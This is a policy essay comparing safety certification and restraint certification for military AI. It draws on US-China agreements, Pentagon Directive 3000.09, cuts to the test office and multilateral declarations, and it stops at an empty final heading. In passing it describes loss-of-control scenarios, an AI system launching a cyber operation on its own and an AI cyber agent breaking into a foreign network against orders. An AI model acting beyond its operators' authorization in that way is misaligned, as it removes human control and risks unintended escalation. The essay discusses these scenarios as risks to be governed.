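# Certifying Military AI Safety and Certifying Military AI Restraint

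## What is the difference between certifying safety and certifying restraint?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for early warning, reconnaissance, cyber operations and weapons guidance. A government that wants to reassure its rivals about these systems can certify safety, stating that it tests and controls them so that they do not go wrong. Or it can certify restraint, stating that it has built fewer systems, or less capable ones, than it could have. The two assurances are easy to confuse because both might be given as signed certificates about the same systems.

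Take an invented state with a force of armed drones that pick out military vehicles by image recognition. One certificate for the force might run:

> The Inspectorate certifies that every drone type in the force passed trials against jamming, decoys and bad weather before it entered service. An operator can call off any attack until ten seconds before impact. A drone that loses its radio link stops searching for targets and flies home. The Inspectorate investigates every failure and can ground the fleet.

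Another might run:

> The Inspectorate certifies that the force holds no more than 400 armed drones, the limit in our agreement with neighboring states. No drone in the force can attack a target that an operator has not approved.

The certificate about trials and call-offs is a safety certification, which is a state's formal statement that it tests, controls and monitors its military AI against accidents and loss of control. The certificate about the ceiling of 400 is a restraint certification, which is a state's formal statement that it has kept within an agreed limit on the capability, quantity or use of its military AI. Neither implies the other. If the state had 5,000 autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, it would break both limits in the restraint certificate. It could still truthfully certify safety if it tested the weapons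 well and could call them back. A state with 300 badly tested drones, each waiting for an operator's approval, could truthfully certify restraint but not safety.

Both kinds of rule appear in the literature on AI treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives two sample rules. The first, a restraint rule, requires developers to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. The second, a safety rule, requires large models inside autonomous weapons to go through training that reduces unintended behavior. Baker takes no position on whether either rule is wise, and treats both as rules that states would need to check.

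*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" in another sense, for a strategy of showing that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, even if it could. That is a promise about future intentions, whereas a restraint certificate concerns a limit that a state is either keeping or breaking when it signs.

Even an honest safety certificate is a weaker assurance than its name suggests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that evaluations cannot yet work as a "certification" that a particular system is safe. Small changes in the wording of a test can shift the result, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which a system might do harm. The Inspectorate can therefore attest to its own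 work on the trials, the call-off link and the investigations much more firmly than to what the drones will do.

### Declaring, checking and reassuring

The Inspectorate is a state's national certifier. It examines the state's military AI and signs the certificate. Much of its evidence comes from test and evaluation, the trials and analysis a military uses to decide whether a system works as intended and fails safely. The state makes a declaration when it sends the certificate to other governments. Misreporting means making a declaration that contains a false statement or omits something in a misleading way.

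Verification means checking a state's declaration against evidence that the state does not wholly control. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, define it as the ability to detect non-compliance, and assume an opponent who is trying to hide something. In this sense, the Inspectorate's own examination, however thorough, is not verification for anyone abroad.

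In nuclear nonproliferation, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, as Baker describes, and international inspectors then take measurements, check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. An earlier version of the system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. A declaration can therefore be accurate about every facility it lists and still mislead by omitting a secret one.

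A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, meant to reduce suspicion between rivals without limiting arms, such as a notification or a data exchange. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would give states a forum for sharing information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. A safety certificate that a state sends to its rivals but lets nobody check is also a confidence-building measure. A restraint certificate belongs to arms control because it attests to a limit.

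Rivals cannot even assume that they mean the same thing by the same words. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and they found they needed a glossary from each side to be sure what the other meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one.

### Why military AI needs a separate answer

An international agency could issue such certificates to make them believable, but many plans for an AI agency leave out the armed forces. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, for how well they oversee AI. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. The proposal covers all AI except what is "built under the direct authority of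 the state for sensitive purposes", and it gives military and intelligence work as examples of those purposes.

Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. Private firms do most of the leading work, civilian rules look feasible because aviation and shipping offer models, and arms control is slow and often fails, so other regulation should not wait for it. They also call regulating military AI urgent and want governments to pursue it in parallel. They do not list states' refusal to admit foreign inspectors as a reason, but the fear of leaking secrets does shape their design, in which domestic regulators would examine the firms and act as a "firewall" between them and the international body.

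The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote, set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and also confined both to the "non-military domain". National laws often exclude military AI too. The European Union's AI Act does so most clearly, exempting systems sold exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defense out of its count because governments often do not publish their military rules, whose "absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

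Civilian and military AI overlap. Patell and Guest point to the US government's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as a sign of its interest in buying AI for military uses. A company's model may therefore have had extensive civilian testing before it reaches a defense ministry. That testing is useful, but it is unlikely to have covered jammed radio links or an enemy who paints decoys.

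Some plans do extend to military sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inspections of military production facilities among its options, but says that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy would probably be a large barrier. Soviet objections to on-site inspection were also an obstacle to arms control during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead.

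That refusal eventually ended. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections and, according to Baker, even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But while counting missiles mainly reveals how many there are, studying how a drone recognizes a truck may also reveal how to fool it. Satellite images cannot show whether the drone's software waits for an operator's approval.

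National certification avoids this by leaving out the foreign inspector. Each state examines its own forces, signs its own certificate and sends it abroad. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a range of oversight that runs from self-reporting, through audits of how states regulate, to inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out at nuclear sites. National certification is at the self-reporting end. It keeps the civilian plan's firewall but drops the outside body that was supposed to be on the other side. It also loses the penalty, since an import ban would have little effect on a state that does not export its drones.

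Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who observed that an elevator sign saying "the owner of the house has inspected it" might not have the same credibility as one reporting an independent inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the same view of military AI, and calls for rigorous verification by several parties in place of the self-verification that current AI commitments rely on. If that is right, national certificates are worth little, whatever they certify. They would be worth more on a subject where states have reason to tell the truth even when no one checks, and safety is the natural candidate.

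### What a safety certificate is supposed to prevent

Four kinds of event come up in discussions of military AI safety, and they call for different precautions.

An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails or misreads its surroundings. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022), a Washington think tank, gives the example of weapons on high alert that mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. CNAS notes that nuclear command in the United States and China still requires a human decision, while some shipboard defenses do not. If a ship's defensive system fired on a harmless aircraft, that would be an accident in this sense.

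A machine may work perfectly when someone uses it without authorization. For example, a battery commander might send armed drones across a border against orders. The fault is the commander's, and more testing of the drones would not prevent it, so the remedy is to control who can launch them.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a government or commander deliberately takes a step that sets off a wider conflict nobody wanted. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, one way AI can cause this is by giving decision-makers bad information, because the system is insecure, poorly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem. For example, an intelligence system might label a supply convoy as mobile missile launchers. A general with the proper authority might then order a strike on the convoy, and the weapon would hit its intended target.

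Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, an AI system might launch a military cyber operation on its own. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that such an operation, or AI interference with a nuclear command network, could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

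The boundary is hard to find in practice. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) quotes Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, on the spread of AI through early warning and reconnaissance: "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". A national certifier would have to certify that its forces have not passed that point.

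All four can do spillover harm, which is the damage that one state's accident does to other states, including through mistaken retaliation. A malfunction may look like an attack to outsiders. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes how other states see a technical failure as an action by a military platform, and how the harmed state may use its own forces against whoever it believes attacked it.

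### The hypothesis

The case for certifying safety alone runs in three steps.

1. An accident with one rival's military AI can hurt both rivals.
2. Each rival therefore wants the other to be careful.
3. Reports on safety should therefore be more honest than reports on restraint.

The first two steps are familiar. CNAS (2021) based its case for confidence-building measures in military AI on all countries' shared interest in preventing inadvertent war. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which looks plausible when applied to the invented drone force. If the state secretly keeps 600 drones despite a ceiling of 400, it gains an advantage in a war because it has 200 more than its neighbor prepared for. If it secretly skips the trials, its drones may attack the wrong vehicle, possibly one of its own, which seems to bring only danger to both states.

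The claim requires safety reports to be more candid than reports on restraint, not perfectly candid. The third step still does not follow from the second, because a state can sincerely want its rival to be careful and yet prefer not to describe its own carelessness. Whether the state reports its carelessness anyway depends on its incentives, so answering that question requires a model of them.

The hypothesis could fail for at least four reasons. First, states may keep failures secret, since a frank account of how a drone fails may show an enemy how to make it fail. Second, a government that admits to accidents may look incompetent to its rivals, allies and voters. Third, Trager and colleagues warn that states behind in the technology may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) lists the mere perception of a race to field military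 AI as a danger. Fourth, safety may be hard to separate from capability, because a drone that obeys its orders and can tell a truck from a bus is both safer and a better weapon.

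## What would each certificate actually say, and who would sign it?

The sample certificates for the invented drone force were a few lines long. A rival reading them would want to know which jammers the Inspectorate tried, who counted the 400 drones, and how senior the signing official was.

Much of the text for the safety certificate already exists. In December 2024, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished a white paper on testing military AI after nearly two years of unofficial talks, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The core of the white paper is a list of 22 practices, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation). The list doesn't bind any government, but Chinese and American specialists could both accept it, so it is a fair guide to what their governments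 might accept in a certificate.

### The safety certificate

The certificate would start from a hazard analysis, which describes what could go wrong and how badly. The experts want test plans to identify the catastrophic errors that could occur in operations, especially in strategic command and control, and to explain how forces would prevent, detect and repair them. They also want "red teams" to attack a system's design and the assumptions behind it, looking for errors that nobody anticipated. A red team might discover, for example, that the drones mistake a combine harvester for a rocket launcher.

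Trials should use data from conditions as close as possible to real operations. The experts concede that such data may be scarce, since an enemy will try to stop anyone from collecting it, so developers may have to add synthetic data and testers may have to use simulations. The Inspectorate should therefore state how much of its evidence came from a simulator and how it checked the simulator against reality. CNAS (2025) warned that a system's technical performance measures may not correlate with its performance in operations. For example, a drone that recognizes nearly every truck in a photo library may do much worse in smoke.

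Trial results hold only for conditions like those tested, so the certificate has to state the approved operating environment. The Inspectorate might approve the drones for daylight flights over open farmland. If the army then wanted to use them in a city, the experts would first require it to repeat the hazard analysis and testing.

The operators need testing too. The experts want to know how far people can supervise the system under operational conditions, so that commanders and operators remain responsible for targeting decisions. An operator who might easily call off a bad attack when watching one drone from a quiet room may not notice the mistake in time when watching twenty under shellfire, even if the call-off link works.

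Testers would also have to check what happens when things go wrong. The list calls for failsafe modes and for rollback, or returning to an earlier version of the software. In the sample certificate, a drone that loses its radio link flies home. To certify that, the Inspectorate should jam some drones in flight and check whether they return.

A software update can make all of these results out of date. The experts treat testing as a process that continues until the system is retired, although a routine update may need less of it than a first deployment. They are especially wary of systems that keep learning in service, which may drift into states that nobody has tested. The Inspectorate would have to forbid such learning or explain how it keeps the changes within bounds.

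Once the drones are in service, the forces would monitor whether they still meet their performance goals and correct any that don't. The list is much vaguer about accidents. It suggests that governments consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", including which incidents qualify, whether an investigation should reach beyond national jurisdiction, and how much to disclose. It leaves all of these questions open, though a rival would care about them most.

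The experts are just as careful about publication. Where national security allows, they want states to consider releasing:

- their documentation standards, policy and doctrine for designing military AI;
- the criteria by which they decide how rigorously to test safety-critical components;
- the criteria by which they rate the severity of possible accidents;
- their standards for legal review, and their procedures for including AI in wider assessments of risk.

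These are all rules and criteria. The experts want test results to reach "relevant stakeholders", such as military commanders and civilian leaders, but they do not ask states to publish those results. A state could therefore follow the publication practice in full, and its rivals would learn how it tests drones but not whether any drone passed. A safety certificate would add the claim that the drones passed, which outsiders cannot check from published rules.

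### The restraint certificate

A restraint certificate would be shorter, because a limit takes less explaining than a testing program. The Inspectorate might certify that the armed forces held 397 armed drones on a given date, that no drone can select a person as a target, and that the armed forces have trained no AI model using more than an agreed amount of computing power. To certify the last claim, it would need records from every data center the military uses, including any it rents.

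It might also certify that no AI system can launch a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the committee's wording, an AI system could choose the targets as long as a person decided whether to fire. A certificate would have to specify which of these steps it covers.

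Signing the two certificates also requires different knowledge. The Inspectorate can certify the safety of one drone type after examining it. To certify a ceiling on numbers, it must know about every base, unit and contractor, including secret programs whose managers may not want to inform it. It could sign a false restraint certificate in good faith if another part of its own government hid drones from it.

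### Promises that are both

Many promises would fit in either certificate. A rule that a human must approve every target prevents some accidents, but it also slows the force down. One can sort such promises by asking whether a state that complies gives up an advantage over a rival that does not. If so, the state has a reason to cheat, whatever the certificate is called. The table applies this test to the drone force and a few related promises.

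| Promise | What would a rival gain by ignoring it? | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Test every drone type against jamming and decoys | Some money and time, but a less reliable weapon | Mostly safety |
| Investigate every serious accident | Very little, since it would repeat its mistakes | Safety |
| Let an operator call off an attack | Little, unless the radio link gives away the drone's position | Mostly safety |
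| Retest after every software update | Quicker changes when the enemy changes tactics | Both |
| Field no untested system | New weapons months earlier | Both |
| Have a human approve every target | Faster attacks, and drones that can fight on under jamming | Both |
| Keep drones inside a set area | Little if its own commanders set the area; longer reach if a treaty does | Depends on who sets the area |
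| Let no AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Perhaps surer retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders, with a risk of launching by mistake | Both |
| Never attack people, only vehicles | The ability to attack infantry | Restraint |
| Hold no more than 400 drones | A bigger force | Restraint |
| Train no model above a computing cap | More capable models | Restraint |

Several of these answers would change with circumstances. In peacetime, a state gives up little by promising not to field untested systems, because nobody needs the weapon next month. In a war, or in a race that feels like one, a rival that skips the trials gets a weapon that half works while the careful state has none. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January 2026 AI strategy memo in which US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect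 alignment". An official who believes this will think a long testing program helps the other side, so a promise that is a safety measure for one government can be a sacrifice for another.

The test measures only what a state gives up by keeping a promise, not what it gives up by reporting honestly on it. A state might investigate every drone accident thoroughly and still lie to its rivals about the findings.

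### Who would sign for the United States?

The nearest American equivalent to a safety certificate is a review inside the Pentagon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

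At that second stage the officials must verify much of what the 22 practices cover. For example, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions off. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially.

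Almost all of this concerns safety. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official whose office handled the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Commanders set even the directive's geographic limit themselves, since a weapon must complete its attack within an area consistent with their intentions, break off, or ask for further input.

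The review leaves a lot out. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover an intelligence system that mislabels a supply convoy as missile launchers, or an AI agent that launches a cyber operation on its own. Some weapons that it does cover need no senior review, such as operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2026 defense act, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, and Basumallik and colleagues note that the notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports to Congress through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. A certificate could draw on these reports,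 but they are written for congressional committees.

The directive is also easy to change, because it is a department policy, not a statute. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that an update that significantly reduced safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

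Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 had replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official explained that this followed the department's style guide and was not an intentional change. Neither edition made clear what "appropriate levels of human judgment" are, or who decides. If an American official certified compliance with the directive, a foreign reader would need to know which edition the official meant and how the Pentagon was interpreting it that year.

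Congress could make the rules firmer. The Senate committee's draft would write the review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, Liang reports. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's did not reach the floor, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing two separate texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

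### The Pentagon's test office

Another possible signatory is the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office has a stronger legal basis than the directive. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* recounts that Congress created the office in 1983, and the law requires it to oversee operational testing for all major weapons programs. It also has relevant expertise, having issued a manual for testing AI in December 2024, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*.

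The individual services run most of the tests, and the office gives a second opinion from outside the services that want the weapon. It evaluates the testing of the systems it oversees and has a seat on the working group that supports the reviewers, but its director is not among the officials who approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. A policy official, the head of acquisition and a senior military officer give final approval, and at least one of them is responsible for getting weapons to the forces.

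The office has also shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). He said the cuts would remove redundancy and save more than $300 million a year. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports that the cuts also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

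GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, has the most detailed figures. The office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Over roughly the same period, its oversight list fell from 265 weapons programs to 173. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programs to cover, or programs outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also worried that the services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid some tests. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

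Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That may be right about the weapons, since the services still test them, but the cuts matter more for a certificate, whose value to a foreign reader lies largely in the second opinion. An undocumented shortfall could also make a certificate false even if no one lied. Whatever the law says about the office's duties, a defense secretary was able to halve its staff with a memo and put a Navy testing official in temporary charge.

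### Britain's different standard

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for military AI in Joint Service Publication 936, last updated in November 2024. The publication's standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. The ministry's wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The standard in the American directive is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

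These phrases could lead certifiers to different answers, even though they sound interchangeable. Suppose an operator watches a drone choose a truck and has eight seconds to stop it. A British certifier might accept that as oversight. An American certifier might accept it too, or might object that nobody exercised judgment about the truck. Since even close allies could disagree about the same drone, a rival reading their signed certificates would also need each country's definitions.

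## What have governments already promised about military AI?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Governments have instead made political promises in joint statements, declarations that any state can join, and readouts (the summaries each side publishes after its leaders meet). The promises made by the United States and China matter most here because they are the rivals most likely to need certificates from each other.

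### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported the agreement in almost the same words in their official summaries of the meeting.

The promise concerns both safety and restraint, as does any rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Both sides probably gave up little by making it, since nuclear command in both countries already required a human decision, as CNAS had noted two years earlier.

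The statement also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the information behind that decision, so an AI system could still interpret radar data as a missile attack and recommend a response. AsiaOne reports that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems. Neither government has to report on how it keeps the promise, and nobody checks whether it does.

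### A dialogue and an alert channel

The Biden administration held one formal round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to restart the talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They committed to discussing safety, but not to any safety measure or limit. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

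Former American officials told Chow that the talks served American interests because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but both delegations also have good reason to say little about what goes wrong with their own systems, because the other side could learn their vulnerabilities.

The arrangements became more concrete in September. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two had discussed issues relating to AI. Later that week Xi visited the White House, and the two governments announced an agreement in slightly different terms, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater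 Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," so the two texts may mean the same thing. But the term could also be read as covering only the most advanced models. Suppose one of the invented state's drones crosses a border and destroys a neighbor's truck. The image-recognition software that chose the truck is AI, but an official deciding whether to send an alert might well doubt that it is superintelligence.

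According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, China's readout also affirmed the principle that "AI must be kept under human control" and said that the two countries could jointly prevent the technology's misuse and abuse. The White House's text on the dialogue and the channel contains no equivalent statement. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

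In a speech on November 10, Bessent described the plans more fully, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. This is the closest Washington and Beijing have come to safety certification, but it still falls well short because, as with the experts' 22 practices, each government would learn the other's methods but not its results. The phrase "before their release" also fits a company's product better than a weapon, which a military fields without releasing it to anyone.

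The channel is just as unfinished. Bessent gave no start date or procedure for handling alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

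### Why the September arrangements are not arms control

Lonergan argues for judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

In her account, both governments face the same tradeoff between competing in AI and acting on the fears they share about it. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Their shared fears are mainly about AI systems involved in nuclear decisions. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Confidence-building measures appeal to governments in this position because such measures let them act on the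 shared fears without slowing down in the competition.

Lonergan's classification looks right, and it matters for honesty. A government can't violate the September arrangements by building a better weapon, so it doesn't need to lie about its weapons to look compliant. But it can keep quiet about an accident. If an American cyber agent broke into a Chinese network against orders and the US government said nothing, the government would not break any published rule, because neither country has published a threshold for sending an alert. It would not be misreporting either, since it would have made no declaration that could be false or misleading.

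The two governments may also disagree about which incidents are serious. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore consider it a serious incident if an American model spread political material in China, while Washington might not consider it an incident at all.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from him:

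- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises are very different. Suppose a general orders 400 drones to search a province for a day and destroy any military truck they find. A human launched the operation, so the general has kept the third promise. But the drones then choose hundreds of targets without human approval, and if each choice is a military decision, the general has broken the first. Whether the general has kept the second depends on whether "autonomous" refers to the operation or to the individual attacks. The broadest reading of the understanding is close to the restraint certificate's pledge that no drone can attack a target that an operator has not approved, while the narrowest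 is so weak that almost any army could sign it today.

The Chinese government's account of the meeting does not include what Bessent described, though Xi may well have agreed to it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military operations, although it records other things as agreed, including an action plan for the wider relationship. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

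Bessent, a cabinet member, said that rivalry would not affect the understanding, because there was "nothing to do with competition" in requiring a human for a major operation. This is the argument for certifying safety alone. He is right if the requirement only means that a human must approve starting a war, since no general wants a war to start without their approval. He is wrong if it means that a human must approve every target, because a state gains an advantage by ignoring that rule.

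The Shenzhen understanding, which came two weeks after Lonergan's article, goes further than the September arrangements because it limits use, if only vaguely. But both governments announced the September arrangements in writing, whereas the public knows of this limit mainly from one official's interview. Trump and Xi could put the limit in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

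### What the experts had asked for

Shortly before Xi's September visit, two members of the unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security published more precise proposals, which AsiaOne summarizes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

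Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes explicit red lines: no AI system should decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and health care should be protected. Bessent's three versions show how much the governments need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which Jiang also wants so that the two countries can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

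Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate. Over a hotline, the first government could explain that the response was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and she argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

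Like the 2024 nuclear statement, the red lines combine safety and restraint, but they would require states to give up more military advantage. A state that let AI agents attack an enemy's command network as soon as they found a weakness might gain an advantage in the first minutes of a war. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

It is also unclear who in Washington would receive a Chinese certificate. China handles AI in its Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States has no single equivalent and splits the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. The Treasury Secretary has spoken for the United States most often on these agreements.

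### Declarations open to many states

The fullest set of safety promises is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise to test their military AI rigorously within well-defined uses, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The invented state could include much of this in its safety certificate.

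The first version of the declaration, from February 2023, also called for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The final version, from November of that year, kept the rules on testing and training but left out this clause, which was the one closest to restraint.

Endorsing states also pledge to release appropriate information about how they are carrying out the measures. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a reporting duty, but it is weak because each state decides what is appropriate and nobody reviews what it releases.

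A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support among the major powers. Both the United States and China endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, which takes the figures from Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily.

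Jin says that the United States refused because it wanted to protect its technological lead, and that China refused because the declaration's vague principles could entrench Western dominance. Jin reports for a Beijing newspaper and is not a neutral source on American motives, but also describes two obstacles that the countries share. The first is that the declaration's general principles do little about concrete dangers such as misjudgment on the battlefield. The second is that military AI is so secret that each state fears its rivals will sign the rules and break them. Jin calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

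Jin's second obstacle, a prisoner's dilemma, seems to count against the hypothesis that safety agreements avoid the incentive to cheat. The A Coruña declaration covered responsible use rather than limits on weapons, so if the hypothesis were right, the dilemma should not have been an obstacle. But this is only one reporter's explanation, and the two governments may simply have disliked the forum. They agreed to AI talks with each other within the year.

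China made its own promise at A Coruña. In its readout of the summit, the Foreign Ministry promised to "refrain from engaging in an AI arms race with other countries" and to maintain policy transparency, while continuing to modernize its forces with AI. This is a promise of restraint, but it includes no number or definition, so nobody could show that China had broken it.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI as a whole, a subject it had excluded from its AI scientific panel and global dialogue. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The resolution does not limit any system or require states to report on their testing. Separate UN talks cover autonomous weapons.

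### Many promises and no certificates

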